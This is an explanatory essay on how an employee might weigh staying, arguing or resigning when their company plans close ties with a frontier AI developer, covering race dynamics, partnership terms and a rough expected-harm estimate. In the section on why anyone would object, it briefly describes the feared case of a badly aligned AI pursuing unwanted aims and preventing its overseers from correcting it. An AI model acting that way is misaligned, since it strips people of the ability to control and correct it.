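# Whether to stay, bargain or leave when your employer plans close ties with a frontier AI developer

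## The situation and the three options

Most companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) buy the most powerful kinds from a handful of developers, or supply those developers with chips, data, money or customers. Some of their employees believe that the developers are on the way to building something that could kill a great many people, possibly everyone. When their employer plans close ties with one of these developers, they can go along with the plan, try to change it, or leave.

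A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An AI-adjacent company uses, supplies, funds or distributes those models but does not train frontier models itself. Examples include a chip maker, a publisher that licenses its archive, an insurer whose staff draft letters with a chatbot, and a company that trains small, specialised models of its own. A close tie is a relationship beyond ordinary purchasing, such as joint development or shared ownership.

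### One employee's question

An employee of an AI-adjacent company once described this problem on a public internet forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. The post probably dates from spring 2023, since one reply mentions a recent banking crisis. The employee held a fairly senior job at a software start-up of under 100 people, enjoyed it more than any earlier job, and counted many colleagues among their closest friends. They could get the executives to listen but could not veto the company's strategy.

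The start-up wrote software for heavy industries, where strict safety standards made customers unlikely to want AI making decisions. It had built its own neural networks for a narrow kind of image and object recognition, and seemed to be ahead in that small market. It did no novel research and published nothing. Then its leadership came to believe that the success of large software companies would depend on AI, and began to consider investing heavily in it.

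The employee could see a few ways for the company to keep prospering without contributing directly to competition among the big AI laboratories. But the executives were also discussing a partnership with one of the leaders. The employee thought the company had a fair chance of forming a "close" partnership with Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which would at least include large-scale use of the partner's computers. The executives would want the closest partnership possible, and the employee had little doubt that the venture capital investors would agree.

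The employee did not want their work to speed up competition between the major AI laboratories, and they thought a close strategic partnership would do that. They did not object to the start-up's own image recognition or to the company doing more AI. If the company chose the worst of the options under discussion, they would seriously consider leaving, which would mean losing daily contact with most of their closest friends. First they planned to gather their thoughts and talk to the founders, who they thought might decide either way.

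They asked the forum whether anyone else had been in a similar position and, if so, how they had weighed it, what they had done, and why. They also asked whether there was any major cloud computing provider outside the four or five giants. Computing was the company's one big cost, so a good alternative supplier might remove much of the reason for a partnership.

Someone who worked at Vast.ai, a smaller seller of computing power, answered the practical question by naming Vast.ai and a couple of other companies. They warned that one of these already had more demand than it could easily meet, and advised pushing for the least harmful option that would still work for the business. Other people compared the possible partners or advised the employee not to worry about indirect effects.

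One commenter thought the employee had no choice to make, because general models from the large developers might well match or beat the start-up's specialised ones. Even a model that only matched them would probably cost less to license than the in-house version cost to maintain. If the start-up kept selling its own model while its nearest rival adopted the general one, the rival would take the market, as had happened many times in technology. The employee replied that this misread the situation, because the company only dabbled in AI and many of the partner's models would fill gaps where it had no product. The employee added that the question had been what other people in this position had done.

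The commenter's case for buying general models was reasonable, since a small company that refuses them on principle may well lose to one that uses them. But a company can license a model without developing products jointly with its supplier, and the closeness of the partnership was what troubled the employee. The argument is also about what the company will do under market pressure, so someone who accepted all of it could still ask whether to be working there when the company did it.

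Nobody who replied described having faced the same decision. There appears to be no published account of what the founders chose or whether the employee stayed. The case illustrates the problem unusually clearly but provides no evidence about which response works.

### Why anyone would object

Frontier developers are trying to build AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and then superintelligence, meaning AI that does it much better. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, explaining the field to outsiders, stresses that many AI researchers sincerely see a reasonable chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, and that anyone who looks for a hidden motive will misunderstand them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to shape this way of thinking, has published papers on the danger since at least 2008. The main fear is about alignment, the task of building AI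 that shares human values. A badly aligned system that was more capable than its overseers might pursue aims nobody wanted, and might be able to stop anyone from correcting it.

Not all leaders of AI developers dismiss this concern. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, judged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it had been in 2023, the year of the start-up employee's question.

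Fear of the technology does not by itself make a partnership wrong, since a doctor may fear a virus and still work with the laboratory that studies it. The fear becomes an objection to a business deal because of race dynamics, meaning competition that pushes developers to build more powerful AI faster than they can make it safe. Two developers may each prefer that both go slowly, but if one slows down alone, it loses customers, staff and investors to the other, and the dangerous system still arrives at about the same time. So neither slows down, and each can truthfully argue that stopping by itself would achieve little. Anything that strengthens one developer, including a partnership, also gives the other a reason to hurry.

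Critics of the developers think this has already happened. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, the writer complains to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, about listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The writer argues that OpenAI's push to scale up its models led Google and others to copy it and compete, and that Anthropic had started down the same path. It is hard to test how much of the competition OpenAI caused, since Google had the researchers, money and commercial motive to build large models anyway.

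It is much harder to dispute that the pressure exists. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter. They wrote that AI companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduced the central passage in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that the signatories were asking for preparation, not a change of pace now.

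These people see the competition from the inside and have no obvious reason to exaggerate how little control their employers have. But believing that "nobody can stop alone" may also be comfortable if your salary depends on not stopping. The letter is still good evidence that many insiders feel the pressure, though it doesn't show how much a software start-up adds to it.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay for people considering jobs at AI developers, describes an institutional pressure to push the frontier, strong enough that it can distort what employees think and say. There is little reason to expect the same pressure, in that form, at an AI-adjacent company that sells software to heavy industry. But a company that buys models from the developers gains from the race between them in the short run, because competition brings better models at lower prices. Its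 managers therefore have no commercial reason to want the race slower.

The most obvious way such a company could contribute is with money. *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, a short forum post, argues that OpenAI needs repeated investment to pay for training runs, the enormous computations that produce a new model. Investors put in money only if they expect a profit, and they can expect one only if OpenAI can charge more for its models than the computing costs. It could do so with uniquely good models, or with ordinary ones if customers had built their products around its systems and did not want to rewrite them. The post therefore proposes free software that would make it easy to swap one developer's model for another's. On this reasoning, a customer that locks itself in helps the developer by more than its monthly payments. The logic holds, but it doesn't show how large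 the effect is, and a company of under 100 people is a small customer.

Many people don't share this worry, probably including several of the start-up's founders. Someone who opposes the partnership because AI is dangerous has to believe that AI far more capable than people is feasible fairly soon, that it would be hard to control, that a faster race makes control harder, and that this deal speeds up the race enough to matter. A colleague can reasonably reject any one of these claims. Amodei concedes that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, and that some or all of the risks he describes may never materialise.

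The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the first of those beliefs but is still hostile to the developers. He thinks their ideological commitment to superintelligence makes them incapable of sensible reform, and he wants somebody to intervene. He doesn't object to AI progress itself, only to the eccentric way a small group of companies pursues it. An employee could use this argument with founders who find talk of human extinction absurd, because a company whose leaders take strange risks in pursuit of superintelligence is a questionable partner even if superintelligence never arrives.

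Some people in the community that worries most hold milder views. In the discussion of *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, one participant argued that start-ups are mostly good because, like most companies in history, they solve problems for people and produce economic value, and that some happen to help with AI safety while others do not. Another participant agreed, but worried that the remark would shut down a conversation about start-ups founded specifically to help with safety. The first participant's argument supports presuming that the image recognition company's ordinary business is good, though a particular partnership might overturn that presumption.

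### How common the situation has become

In 2023 relatively few companies had to think about this. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that 25.0% of US establishments used AI by late 2026, a Census Bureau survey figure that Goldman Sachs economists included in their regular tracker of AI adoption. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, the start-up's sector.

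The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI moved between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. Comparisons with earlier years would be misleading because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function.

The 28.2% of establishments that expect to use AI within six months very likely include current users, which would make the figure a forecast of modest growth from 25.0%. Lichtenberg also writes that "another" 28.2% expect to use it, which would take the total past half, but this is probably a misreading. The Census Bureau's expected figure for the earlier period was 20% to 23%, only slightly above the share already using AI, so it must include current users. Firms have tended to guess low, however, and actual use is now 2.3 points above what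 they predicted six months earlier.

The share of businesses using AI understates the share of workers they employ, because large companies adopt AI more often than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%. If the same ratio held for the latest figure, companies using AI would employ somewhat over 40% of workers.

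All these figures measure AI use. A hairdresser who pays for a chatbot and a company that has given a developer exclusive rights to its data both answer yes to the Bureau's question. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of companies with close ties to a developer, let alone of employees who object to those ties. The start-up employee's position must be far rarer than AI use is in the Census figures, though a growing number of companies could now put their employees in it with a single decision.

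### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for the employee's options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which dealt with what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change an objectionable situation instead of escaping from it. It can range from faint grumbling to violent protest, according to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Before the book, economists had studied exit and neglected voice, while political scientists had treated the choice as one between voice and acquiescence and overlooked exit.

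Loyalty is attachment to the organisation, and it affects the choice between exit and voice. A loyal member puts off leaving and meanwhile has a reason to try to improve things. The start-up employee could stay and argue against the partnership, work on something unrelated to it, or say nothing, and only the first is voice in Hirschman's sense.

Bargaining is stronger when backed by a credible threat to leave. If the founders know that a senior colleague may resign over the partnership, they have to weigh losing that person against what they would give up by changing the terms. The threat works only if they believe it and would mind the loss. Because this employee is fond of the company, leaving would be a great sacrifice, so the founders might doubt the threat. But if the employee did convince them, the size of the sacrifice would show how serious the objection was, which a threat from a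 bored employee with three other offers would not.

Yet exit can also weaken voice when it is too easy. Hirschman thought the presence of exit could "atrophy the development of the art of voice", because people judge voice by the effort it has taken and the results it has had, and people who always leave never learn what it could have achieved. The loss is worse if the most concerned members leave first. The Washington Monthly gives the example of public school districts, where the parents who would have pressed hardest for reform moved their children to private schools. Hirschman suggested that some of those in charge might even want to keep a small exit open for critics who make them uncomfortable.

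Something similar could happen at an AI-adjacent company. Software engineers can often find other work, and those who fear advanced AI may be quick to leave over a deal they dislike. Each departure is understandable, but after several of them, the company may agree to a deal for even closer ties without anyone objecting. The executives may never learn that the earlier resignations were related to AI.

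The relative burdens of exit and voice also matter, and Hirschman revised his account of them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a later essay that shares his book's title, he recalled having treated exit as generally free, except where loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. He conceded that this had underrated voice, because the effort can become a benefit when people value taking part in an attempt to change things, apart from the result.

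The original assumption fits shoppers better than employees. For the person at the start-up, exit meant losing a job they loved and seeing far less of close friends, while voice meant, at least at first, talking to founders who already listened. Hirschman counted firms among the organisations that people join intending to stay, and thought voice mattered most where people found it hard to leave and lost a lot by doing so. He also warned that voice is never easy and can be dangerous, because many organisations do not want to hear it. A junior employee at a large company, with no access to the people negotiating the deal, has less reason to prefer voice over exit than the person at the start-up did.

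Hirschman also points out that leaving an organisation does not protect a person from effects that reach everybody. A customer who switches brands can avoid a bad product, but if frontier AI is as dangerous as the employee fears, they would face the same danger after resigning from the start-up. Resigning would withdraw their labour, and Hirschman thought its main further use in such cases was as a protest, after which the person could oppose the organisation from outside. If nobody connects the resignation with the partnership, the employee would need another reason to resign, such as not wanting to take part.

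## Finding out what the deal involves

The start-up employee was thinking about resigning over a deal that nobody had negotiated yet. If the deal only covered the use of the partner's computers, the start-up would be an ordinary cloud customer. But a partnership can also involve handing over data, lending engineers or selling part of the company, and an employee who couldn't accept one of these might not mind another.

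### Kinds of tie

The ties below run roughly from the loosest to the tightest, though a loose one sometimes helps a developer more than a tight one.

Paying for access to a model is the loosest tie. The developer gets the fee and whatever data the customer sends, which it may use as its policies and the contract allow. Amazon said in April 2026 that over 100,000 customers were running Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. Few of them matter to Anthropic individually, but customers who pay by use provided about $3.8 billion of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

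In a committed cloud contract, a company promises to spend a minimum amount over several years. In May 2025 Figma, which makes design software, agreed to spend at least $545 million with AWS over five years (InfoQ, *Figma's $300,000 Daily AWS Bill Highlights Cloud Dependency Risks*, 2025). The contract gives AWS predictable income but takes away much of Figma's freedom to switch providers. Figma has told investors that its systems are built specifically for AWS, that AWS can change its terms, and that losing the contract would cause it serious trouble. A frontier developer benefits only indirectly from such a contract, when the cloud company trains frontier models itself or owns part of a developer that does. Given its large computing bill, the start-up was probably heading for at least this kind of deal.

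A data licence may do more for AI progress than a much larger cloud contract. Publishers have licensed their archives to OpenAI, and by 2026 developers also wanted companies' internal emails, chats and documents. They use these records to build simulations in which AI systems practise doing an employee's job. Inc. Russia reported that VanHack, a recruitment company, handed its Slack messages, internal documents and customer database to Micro1, a data broker. Micro1 pays between $100,000 and $2 million for a mid-sized company's data and resells it to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

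The seller gives up confidentiality and cannot realistically get the data back out of a trained model. It also may not own everything it is selling. Mondaq's *Selling Company Data For AI Training* points out that a company's email contains other firms' confidential information, and that most privacy notices to staff were not written with such a sale in mind. *Don't Delete Your Old Slack* (Small, 2026) says that smaller companies rarely qualify for such deals because they produce too little material. The start-up's emails might therefore find no buyer, but unusual data fetches more, and a collection of labelled industrial images is unusual.

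In joint product development, the firm's own staff do some of the work. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it and OpenAI would build software that lets AI agents remember earlier work and carry on long projects, and would develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products. OpenAI gets skilled labour and a product suited to Amazon's customers, while Amazon gives up engineers' time and comes to depend on OpenAI inside its own products. An employee who doesn't want to work on AI capabilities has more reason to worry about joint development than about a cloud contract, because they might be assigned to it.

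The same deal made AWS the only outside cloud company that may sell OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses run teams of AI agents. Exclusive distribution gives the developer a large sales force, access to existing customers and the distributor's good name, but OpenAI gave up its other possible outlets. A small software company is more likely to be the one giving up options, by promising to build only on one developer's models. It then loses its ability to switch, and the developer gains customers who cannot easily leave.

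Every frontier developer needs chips. AMD agreed in October 2025 to provide OpenAI with six gigawatts' worth, measured by the electricity they draw, according to ITPro's *Why Amazon's 'go build it' AI strategy aligns*. OpenAI gets computing power and depends less on AMD's rival Nvidia. AMD gives up capacity it might have sold elsewhere and depends more on OpenAI's growth. A company that regularly supplies training data, as Micro1 does, similarly depends on developers continuing to train for its income.

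In a cross-investment, money goes both ways. Amazon committed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS. By August, Amazon had paid in full and held about 5% of OpenAI, according to *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026). The developer gets cash and computing capacity. The investor spends capital and can no longer claim to be a neutral supplier, because it profits when the developer grows.

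An acquisition gives the developer everything the firm has, including its staff, and the firm loses the right to refuse. In August 2026, management at SpaceX, a rocket company that also owns the Grok models, told employees that it would train Grok on their data, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*. This suggests that under common ownership, people who joined to build rockets can end up contributing to a frontier model.

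A buyer can get much of this without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each reportedly paid to license an AI start-up's technology and hired its chief executive, while the start-up stayed formally independent. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes these deals. An employee who asks only whether the company is for sale could miss such an arrangement.

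### What the large partnership contracts contain

For that report, FTC staff could read documents that outsiders never see. In January 2024 the Commission ordered five companies to hand over agreements and internal analyses and to answer written questions. The orders covered the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. The staff removed confidential details before publishing, so they often write only that "at least one" partnership had a term, without saying which partnership.

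All three partnerships gave the cloud company rights to a share of the developer's profits or value. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion by the time of the study. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies part of the developers' revenue, reportedly including revenue from models the developers sold directly.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, but an investor can have influence without them. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company a right to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. The staff found that cloud companies had used such rights to differing degrees, so having a right in a contract doesn't mean a company has used it.

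OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. At least one contract also barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

The developers promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's computing services, an arrangement the staff call circular spending. In September 2023, Anthropic reportedly committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, when Amazon had agreed to invest up to the same amount in Anthropic. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little this way, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner could not pay.

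Knowledge also moved between the companies. At least one partnership exchanged employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other company, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Changing cloud providers was slow even for a rich developer. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

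The FTC staff warn against applying their findings to all partnerships between cloud companies and developers, let alone to other companies. Still, a start-up that recognises objects in pictures would be in roughly the same position as Anthropic and OpenAI were, as the smaller side that needs computing power from a much larger company. The terms that make leaving hard would therefore probably bind the start-up and not its partner. But the start-up would have less bargaining power than Anthropic, which two very large companies wanted as a partner. A company of that size has little reason to write a special contract for so small a customer. The close partnership the executives describe may be only a standard contract, a discount and a logo on a website, which would remove most of the employee's objection.

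### What to ask before signature

An employee can adapt the questions the FTC attached to the report. It is best to ask them early, because data brokers sometimes give a company only 48 hours to accept an offer, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. Even in slower negotiations, managers become reluctant to reopen terms they have already agreed.

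- Which documents make up the deal, including side letters, and why does management want it? If the main reason is cheaper computing, there may be other ways to get it. If the investors hope the partner will eventually buy the company, the employee should treat the deal as a step towards acquisition.
- What may the partner use to train its models? Ask separately about product data, customers' data, staff messages and feedback on unreleased models. Permission to train on any of these would turn a purchase into a contribution to capabilities work.
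- Will any of the company's staff work on the partner's models, and may they decline? For someone who objects to doing such work personally, the right to decline could be enough to make staying acceptable.
- May the company use competing models and clouds? The FTC asked about any "agreement or expectation" of exclusivity, and the second word is worth copying, because an unwritten understanding can bind a small company almost as firmly as a clause.
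- How much must the company spend, over how long, and does it still pay if it doesn't use the capacity? A long minimum commitment means that the company will go on funding the partner even if the partner's conduct gets worse.
- Will the partner get shares, a board seat, advance notice of decisions or the first right to buy the company? A yes to any of these makes later objections harder to win, since someone with an interest in the partnership will be in the room or will hear about the argument beforehand.
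- What would it take to leave? Ask how much notice the contract requires, how many months the engineers would need to move, and whether the partner can change the terms by itself.
- What will the two companies announce? Some of the cloud companies valued being publicly associated with a leading AI developer, and a developer could likewise gain from the good name of a supplier that heavy industry trusts.

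For an employee who worries mainly about race dynamics, the answers about training data and staff should count most. A frontier developer can replace a small customer's money more easily than scarce data or good engineers. The case for resigning is weak if the employer is only a customer that pays ordinary prices, keeps its data and can leave within a few months. If the employer's engineers will help improve the developer's general models, the employee's worry is justified even if little money is involved.

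Managers may not be able to answer every question, because negotiations are usually confidential and terms change late. A refusal to share a draft is therefore poor evidence of anything sinister. It is more worrying if managers who have the draft have never checked what the partner may do with the company's data.

### Choosing between partners

Two people who answered the start-up employee in 2023 commented on which partner to choose. One thought Amazon was notably further from building human-level AI than Google or Microsoft, because it had no publicly known project at the frontier. They had also heard that developers rarely trained their most advanced language models on AWS. They added that this was the position at the time and that Amazon might catch up. The person from Vast.ai said that if they had to choose a supplier of language models just then, they would choose Anthropic as the least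 problematic.

Amazon kept its distance for perhaps half a year. It agreed to invest in Anthropic in September 2023, and in June 2024 it hired the head of the AI start-up Adept to run a division with "AGI" in its name (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). The remark about training also went out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* describes an Amazon data centre where more than 500,000 of Amazon's own chips run only Anthropic's work.

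Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that by October 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and had promised up to $15 billion more on certain conditions. Amazon held roughly 9% of the company, plus notes that could convert into another 11%. The agreement limits its ownership to 12%, but Amazon can waive this. In December OpenAI (2026) announced joint engineering support with AWS and wrote that its models had grown faster than any other provider's on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. A company that signed with Amazon in 2023 to keep its distance from the AI race would now be paying a large investor in two of the leading competitors.

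Choosing Google or Microsoft instead of Amazon would not have helped. Google trains its own frontier models and has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft backed OpenAI from 2019 and now sells Anthropic's models too. The 2023 reply was probably right that Amazon was the furthest of the three from the frontier. That turned out to matter little to someone signing a contract for several years, though this was not foreseeable at the time.

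The judgement about Anthropic is harder to assess in hindsight because it was a comparison, and the least problematic supplier can still be quite problematic. In the company's favour, it told prospective shareholders that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. Companies selling shares do not normally write this about their industry's product.

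In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (again writing as thezvi) read the same filing closely and was less impressed. He found only a brief mention of existential risk, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concluded that it wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

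That is a fair description of race dynamics, and it comes from a filing by the developer the reply preferred. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Google would have been a better choice, since both face the same competition. An employee could still reasonably prefer Anthropic, but not on the assumption that its customers stay out of the race. In 2023 a customer would have been helping a much smaller company, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 alone.

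The two recommendations have also become hard to tell apart. In 2025, customers made 47% of their purchases from Anthropic through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anyone who buys Claude through AWS is therefore paying both companies that the thread discussed as separate options.

Ties can also loosen, as when OpenAI signed large computing deals with Oracle, AMD and Amazon after its once-exclusive arrangement with Microsoft. A partner's present position is a reasonable basis for a contract that the company can end in a few months, but a less reliable one for a long commitment. Figma's commitment to AWS runs for five years, and Amazon went from no known stake in a frontier developer to large investments in two in only about three. An employee with limited influence over the founders would therefore do better to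 push for a contract that is short and cheap to leave than to argue about which large company to sign with.

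## Estimating what the deal and your work add to the risk

Suppose the start-up becomes an ordinary customer, with a contract it can end and no exchange of data. Its payments would still help fund a frontier developer, and an employee who fears that developer's work might want to know how much the payments add to the risk. Nobody can measure this, but a rough calculation shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

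### A worked example

The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A firm that spends $2 million a year on Anthropic's models would supply about one dollar in every 34,000 of that revenue. If one employee's objection lowers the chance of the deal by 10 percentage points, it removes on average a tenth of the firm's share, or about one dollar in every 340,000.

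To estimate harm from these shares, we need a figure for the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of sales at this level adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. Nobody has established that number. Expected deaths are the number of people who would die in an extinction multiplied by the chance of it happening.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's yearly payment | $2 million | Assumption |
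| Anthropic's yearly revenue | $68 billion | Third quarter of 2026, times four |
| Firm's share | 1 in 34,000 | Calculation |
| Effect of the objection on the chance of a deal | 10 percentage points | Assumption |
| Employee's share | 1 in 340,000 | Calculation |
| Added chance of extinction from a year of sales | 1 percentage point | Assumption |
| People alive | 8.2 billion | Approximate |
| Firm's share of expected deaths | about 2,400 | Calculation |
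| Employee's share of expected deaths | about 240 | Calculation |

You can't judge whether a share of 1 in 340,000 matters until you multiply it by the size of the harm. The harm here is so large that even this tiny share comes to 240 expected deaths, which most people would go to a lot of trouble to prevent.

The 240 is an average, though. On these assumptions, the objection has about a 1 in 34 million chance of preventing extinction, and otherwise it saves nobody. People disagree about whether such small chances should guide a decision. The result also depends heavily on the invented percentage point. If a year of sales adds only a thousandth of a point, the employee's figure falls to about a quarter of one death. I doubt anyone can currently rule out either value, so the calculation can't establish whether the deal is grave or trivial.

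The assumption about influence is almost as uncertain. A junior employee at a large company might change the probability of the deal by 0.1 percentage points, which corresponds to about 2 expected deaths. An engineer the firm could not build the product without might change it by 50 points, or about 1,200 expected deaths.

The employee's ordinary work also adds to the risk. In a firm of 100 people, an equal share of the firm's 2,400 expected deaths would be 24, or fewer if the firm could hire a replacement. On these numbers, a senior person whom the founders listen to can prevent about ten times as many expected deaths by arguing against the deal as by leaving.

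The firm's share also shrinks quickly as Anthropic grows. A year earlier, the same $2 million would have been about 1 in 2,800 of annualised revenue. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) calculates that if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, the next four quarters would bring in about $200 billion. The firm's share would then be 1 in 100,000. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives a 2028 revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion, which implies about the same share. The smaller share is little comfort to an employee, because if the danger grows in step with sales, each dollar does as much harm as before.

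### Corrections to the simple estimate

The example assumes that the difference the firm makes equals its share of revenue. This overstates the difference if other customers would buy whatever the firm did not. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute" (the computing power it needs to train and run its models). If its capacity were fixed, another customer would take the place of any it turned away.

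Economists' standard formula is that when one buyer withdraws from a competitive market, total sales fall by *s*/(*s* + *d*) of what that buyer would have bought, where *s* measures how strongly supply responds to price and *d* how strongly the other buyers respond. If supply is fixed, *s* is zero and total sales don't fall. If supply and demand respond equally, total sales fall by half of the lost purchase. If other customers make up 90% of it, the employee's estimate falls from 240 expected deaths to 24.

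Anthropic can adjust its capacity, however. In the third quarter it secured $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year agreements. With fewer customers it could have bought less. Demand may also weaken. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions on Anthropic's technology, were pushing staff towards in-house tools, and that companies of all kinds were limiting what their engineers spend on AI. A three-year contract signed during a shortage could therefore matter more in its last year than in its first.

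The employee also has to ask where the firm's money would go instead. If the founders dropped Anthropic and signed with OpenAI, the employee's objection would have changed which developer got the money. The objection reduces spending on frontier AI only if the firm buys less of it, for instance because it keeps using its own small models.

Risk may not rise in proportion to sales either. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Digitec, so losing a $2 million customer would hardly delay a training run. But Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such spending, and could struggle to meet its commitments if growth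 slowed. If it came close to missing them, a dollar of sales might matter more than average.

Small customers matter even if Anthropic adds computing only when sales cross a threshold. If it bought computing in blocks of $200 million, a $2 million customer would usually change nothing, but would have about a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a whole block. The average effect would still be $2 million of computing. The estimate does change if risk isn't proportional to sales. If risk rises with the square root of sales, an extra dollar does half as much harm as the average dollar, and the employee's figure is 120. If risk rises with the square of sales, the figure is 480.

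The estimate also leaves out benefits. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) grants that an unusually responsible developer might reduce the danger by moving faster, if this kept less cautious projects from causing problems. Suppose an employee gives a 60% chance that Anthropic's sales add one percentage point to the risk of extinction and a 40% chance that they subtract half a point. The average is then an increase of 0.4 points, and the employee's figure falls to about 96. Someone a little more optimistic about Anthropic would get a negative number and should want the deal to go ahead.

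If the stipulated point is right, everyday benefits matter less, because the firm's product would have to save about 2,400 lives a year to offset the harm from its payments. At a thousandth of a point, the firm's share is only 2.4 expected deaths a year, and safer machinery in heavy industry could plausibly prevent that many. Two colleagues can therefore agree on every detail of the contract and still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is.

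### Ties that bring more than fees

The revenue a developer gets from your firm is a poor measure of a partnership in which your firm also finds it customers. Snowflake, which sells a platform for storing and analysing company data, agreed in 2025 to buy $200 million of services from Anthropic. Blocks and Files' *Snowflake leans into Claude with $200M Anthropic spend as growth holds* (2025) reports that the two companies would also sell AI agents together, and that Snowflake had 12,621 customers. Thousands of them were already using Claude through its platform. A Snowflake employee who counted only the $200 million would miss sales to these customers, though some would have bought Claude elsewhere, and all of them could also choose Google's Gemini models, which Snowflake had just made available.

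An investment needs a separate comparison, with the other capital the developer raises. Anthropic raised $13 billion in a funding round in September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. An investment of $2 million would have been 1 in 6,500 of that round, about five times the firm's share of revenue in the worked example. A year later, Anthropic had $132 billion in hand and was shorter of computing power than of cash. Google's October 2025 agreement to supply it with a million specialised chips therefore probably did more for its progress than a cash investment of the same value would have.

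If the start-up's labelled images made up a hundredth of the useful data of their kind, and that kind of data accounted for a hundredth of a year's improvement in the developer's models, the start-up would contribute 1 part in 10,000 of the improvement. That is over three times its share as a paying customer, without spending anything. Both hundredths are invented, and the real contribution could be close to zero if the developer already has similar images. The employee should compare what the firm provides with the developer's supply of it, and ask how easily the developer could get more.

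### Judging by distance from frontier research

Most people who have faced this kind of choice asked how close the work was to the research that makes general AI more capable, rather than multiplying estimates to calculate the added risk.

In 2022, on the forum where the start-up employee later posted, somebody asked for help judging which companies are safe to work for. One participant ranked jobs roughly as follows, from worst to least bad:

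- Capabilities work at companies trying to build human-level AI, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The participant included companies that claim to work on alignment but really do capabilities research.
- Pioneering machine-learning research at a more general company, such as Facebook.
- General-purpose tools for machine learning, chips designed for it, and companies like Scale, which supplies training data.
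- Far below these, making money for or investing in the parent companies, such as Microsoft and Google.

The participant thought that people in jobs further away than these probably do more good than harm if they give a reasonable part of their income to charity or alignment work.

An ordinary customer of Google or Microsoft belongs in the lowest group. A data licence would raise the start-up to Scale's level, and lending engineers to improve the partner's general models could move those engineers to the top group. This matches the previous section's advice to worry more about data and staff than about fees. The ranking fits investors less well, because buying Microsoft shares on the stock market is very different from giving a developer billions of dollars to train its next model.

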